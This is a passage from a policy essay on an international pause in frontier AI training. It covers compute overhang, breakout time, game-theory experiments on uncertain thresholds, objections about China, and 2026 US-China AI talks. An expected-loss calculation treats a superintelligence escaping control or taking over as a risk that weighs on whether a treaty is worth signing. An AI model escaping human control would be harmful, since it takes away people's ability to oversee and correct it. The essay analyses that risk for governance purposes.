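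The stock of chips could also grow during the halt, because companies would keep buying them to run existing models. If the stock doubled every year for five years and the agreement then collapsed, developers could immediately train models with 32 times the compute they had when the halt began. Without the halt, they would have reached that scale in steps and could have studied each new model before building the next. A failed treaty could therefore cause the sudden jump in ability that its supporters fear, so governments that expect it to fail have some reason not to sign it.

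This argument, often called the overhang problem, is strongest against a halt that doesn't restrict chip production and weakest against the hardwired pause, under which the new chips couldn't train anything. The argument is also weaker if researchers learn how to make AI systems safe in those five years, because a jump afterwards would then be less dangerous than the same jump today.

The online essay *AI Breakout Time* argues for stopping early because a rogue developer would need less time to build a dangerous system if the world paused at a higher level. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. This is a good reason to stop soon, but a weaker reason to cap training below existing systems. MIRI would leave the old models in use, so a rogue developer would start with their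 help, however small new models had to be.

The problem would be much worse if someone trained a dangerous model before the halt. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. Even if its owner deleted it, other governments might have no way to confirm that every copy was gone, and a remaining copy would allow a breakout without another training run.

### Cooperation when nobody can see the threshold

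The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how an unknown threshold affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, groups of ten people played for real money. Each player could contribute up to 20 counters, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every counter contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 counters, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge an amount, but didn't have to keep their pledges.

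Without the threatened loss, a selfish player would contribute nothing, because even the cheapest counter costs twice what it returns to its owner. With the threat, each player spends €6 if everyone contributes 15 counters, and anyone who holds one back saves at most €1 but loses €15. Each player therefore does better by contributing as long as the others do, and groups usually reached the target.

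In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each extra counter contributed in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. With the usual €0.05 return, that player gains €0.20, far less than the €1 that an expensive counter costs. The ten players together gain €2, so the group does best if everybody contributes everything, but players contributed so little that the loss became almost inevitable. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, varying between €10 and €20, players still cooperated.

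Barrett and Dannenberg's second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, the dividing line should be a range about 16 counters wide, because at that width a single expensive counter reduces its owner's expected loss by enough to cover its cost.

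These results are awkward for supporters of a cap, because the uncertainty that makes a low cap prudent for the world also weakens each government's own reason to accept one. Any single training run probably won't cross the threshold, and a government that forbids the run bears the whole loss. On the rough guess used earlier, the danger threshold is uncertain by several powers of ten, which is surely on the wrong side of any such dividing line. Governments might publicly agree that AI must stay below a dangerous level and still let their own developers continue, much as the players broke their pledges.

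In the experiment, the group's total contribution decided the outcome, so generous players could make up for a selfish one. With AI, one developer could cross the danger threshold even if all the others stayed below it. But that developer's government would also be risking its own population, so if it feared AI takeover, it would have a stronger selfish reason to hold back than a player whose counter made only a small difference.

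The players also couldn't inspect or punish one another. A treaty can penalize anyone who exceeds the cap, which is a known number even though the danger threshold isn't. In the uncertain version of the game, if the other nine players contribute everything, a player who keeps the ten expensive counters gains €8 on average. A fine slightly above €8 would make full contribution the best choice for everyone. The experiments suggest that inspections and sanctions matter more when the threshold is unknown, because fear of the disaster alone won't make parties keep an agreement.

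### Would a halt hand AI to authoritarian states?

Amodei's case against a pause rests largely on China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is too valuable to them and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their advantage in computing power. But Amodei's September essay called for coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible while keeping those controls.

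This is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that China also accepts and inspectors can check. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered everyone, since his answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China. In the online discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter asks what evidence about AI risk would persuade China to stop, and how Amodei might find it.

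Other critics question the premise. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that authoritarianism is about how a government treats its own people, while aggression is what matters to other countries. Amodei himself says that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The distinction is fair, but a government with a decisive advantage in AI would risk less by acting aggressively, so its past restraint offers limited reassurance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, governing it can't stop at the borders of one coalition. It calls for verification that works between rivals who don't trust each other, and for a UN process to design it.

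Who builds superintelligence first matters only if the builder can control it, so the chance of takeover affects how reliable a treaty has to be. Suppose that, for the United States, takeover would be ten times as bad as domination by a rival, and that it has an 80% chance of winning a race. If the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control whoever builds it, the expected loss from racing, counted in units of rival domination, is

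0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.18

If a rival secretly broke a treaty and succeeded, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The treaty is therefore better as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 1.18/1.9, or about 62%. The limit falls to 27% if the chance of takeover is only 1%, and to 20%, the same as the chance of losing the race, if there is no chance of takeover. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, which would lower all these limits. Even so, someone who takes the risk of takeover seriously could prefer a treaty with quite imperfect inspections, while someone who dismisses it would need the inspections to work nearly every time.

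### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI risk in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

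Little followed until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At their September summit they added a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. American officials call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the two sides are negotiating about ASI.

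In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

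None of the announced results limits training. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who expect a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He says China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

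The talks resemble the small first steps in MIRI's staged plan, and a habit of reporting incidents could later extend to reporting large training runs. But the two countries are in dispute over the chips that any cap would depend on. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that the new American controls reach data centres overseas and that China's account of the summit left out AI chips. To Washington, export controls preserve a lead and could later help enforce a treaty against countries that refuse to sign. Beijing would have to either accept a treaty that used the same controls against others while they still applied to China,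 or negotiate their removal first. The two governments' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
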